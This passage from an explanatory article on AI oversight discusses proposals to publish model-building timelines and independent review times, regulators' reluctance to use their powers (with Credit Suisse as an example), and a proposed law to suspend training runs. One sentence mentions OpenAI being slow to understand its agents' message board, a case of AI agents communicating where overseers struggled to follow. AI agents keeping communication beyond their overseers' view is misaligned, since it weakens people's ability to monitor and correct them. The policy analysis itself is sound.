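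For the third question, they suggest publishing how long the company took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to finish a review agreed in advance. Neither number measures safety, since a long review can be a bad one. Together, the numbers would show whether a company was starting on the next model before questions about the last one were answered. OpenAI was slow to understand its agents' message board, which suggests that such a backlog can build up even among people with full access.

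Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that publishing all this would not make a company accountable. It would make a later law easier to write, because legislators could see which powers can be used in practice. Even a law may not be enough if regulators are reluctant to use their powers. Swiss regulators had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about it for years, but they never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

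In 2026 the Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market, while METR's researchers, who could see much of Anthropic's evidence, had no power to stop anything. A law could allow a training run to be suspended when embedded evaluators report a serious finding, with the same short expiry and court review that would suit an emergency order on a release.
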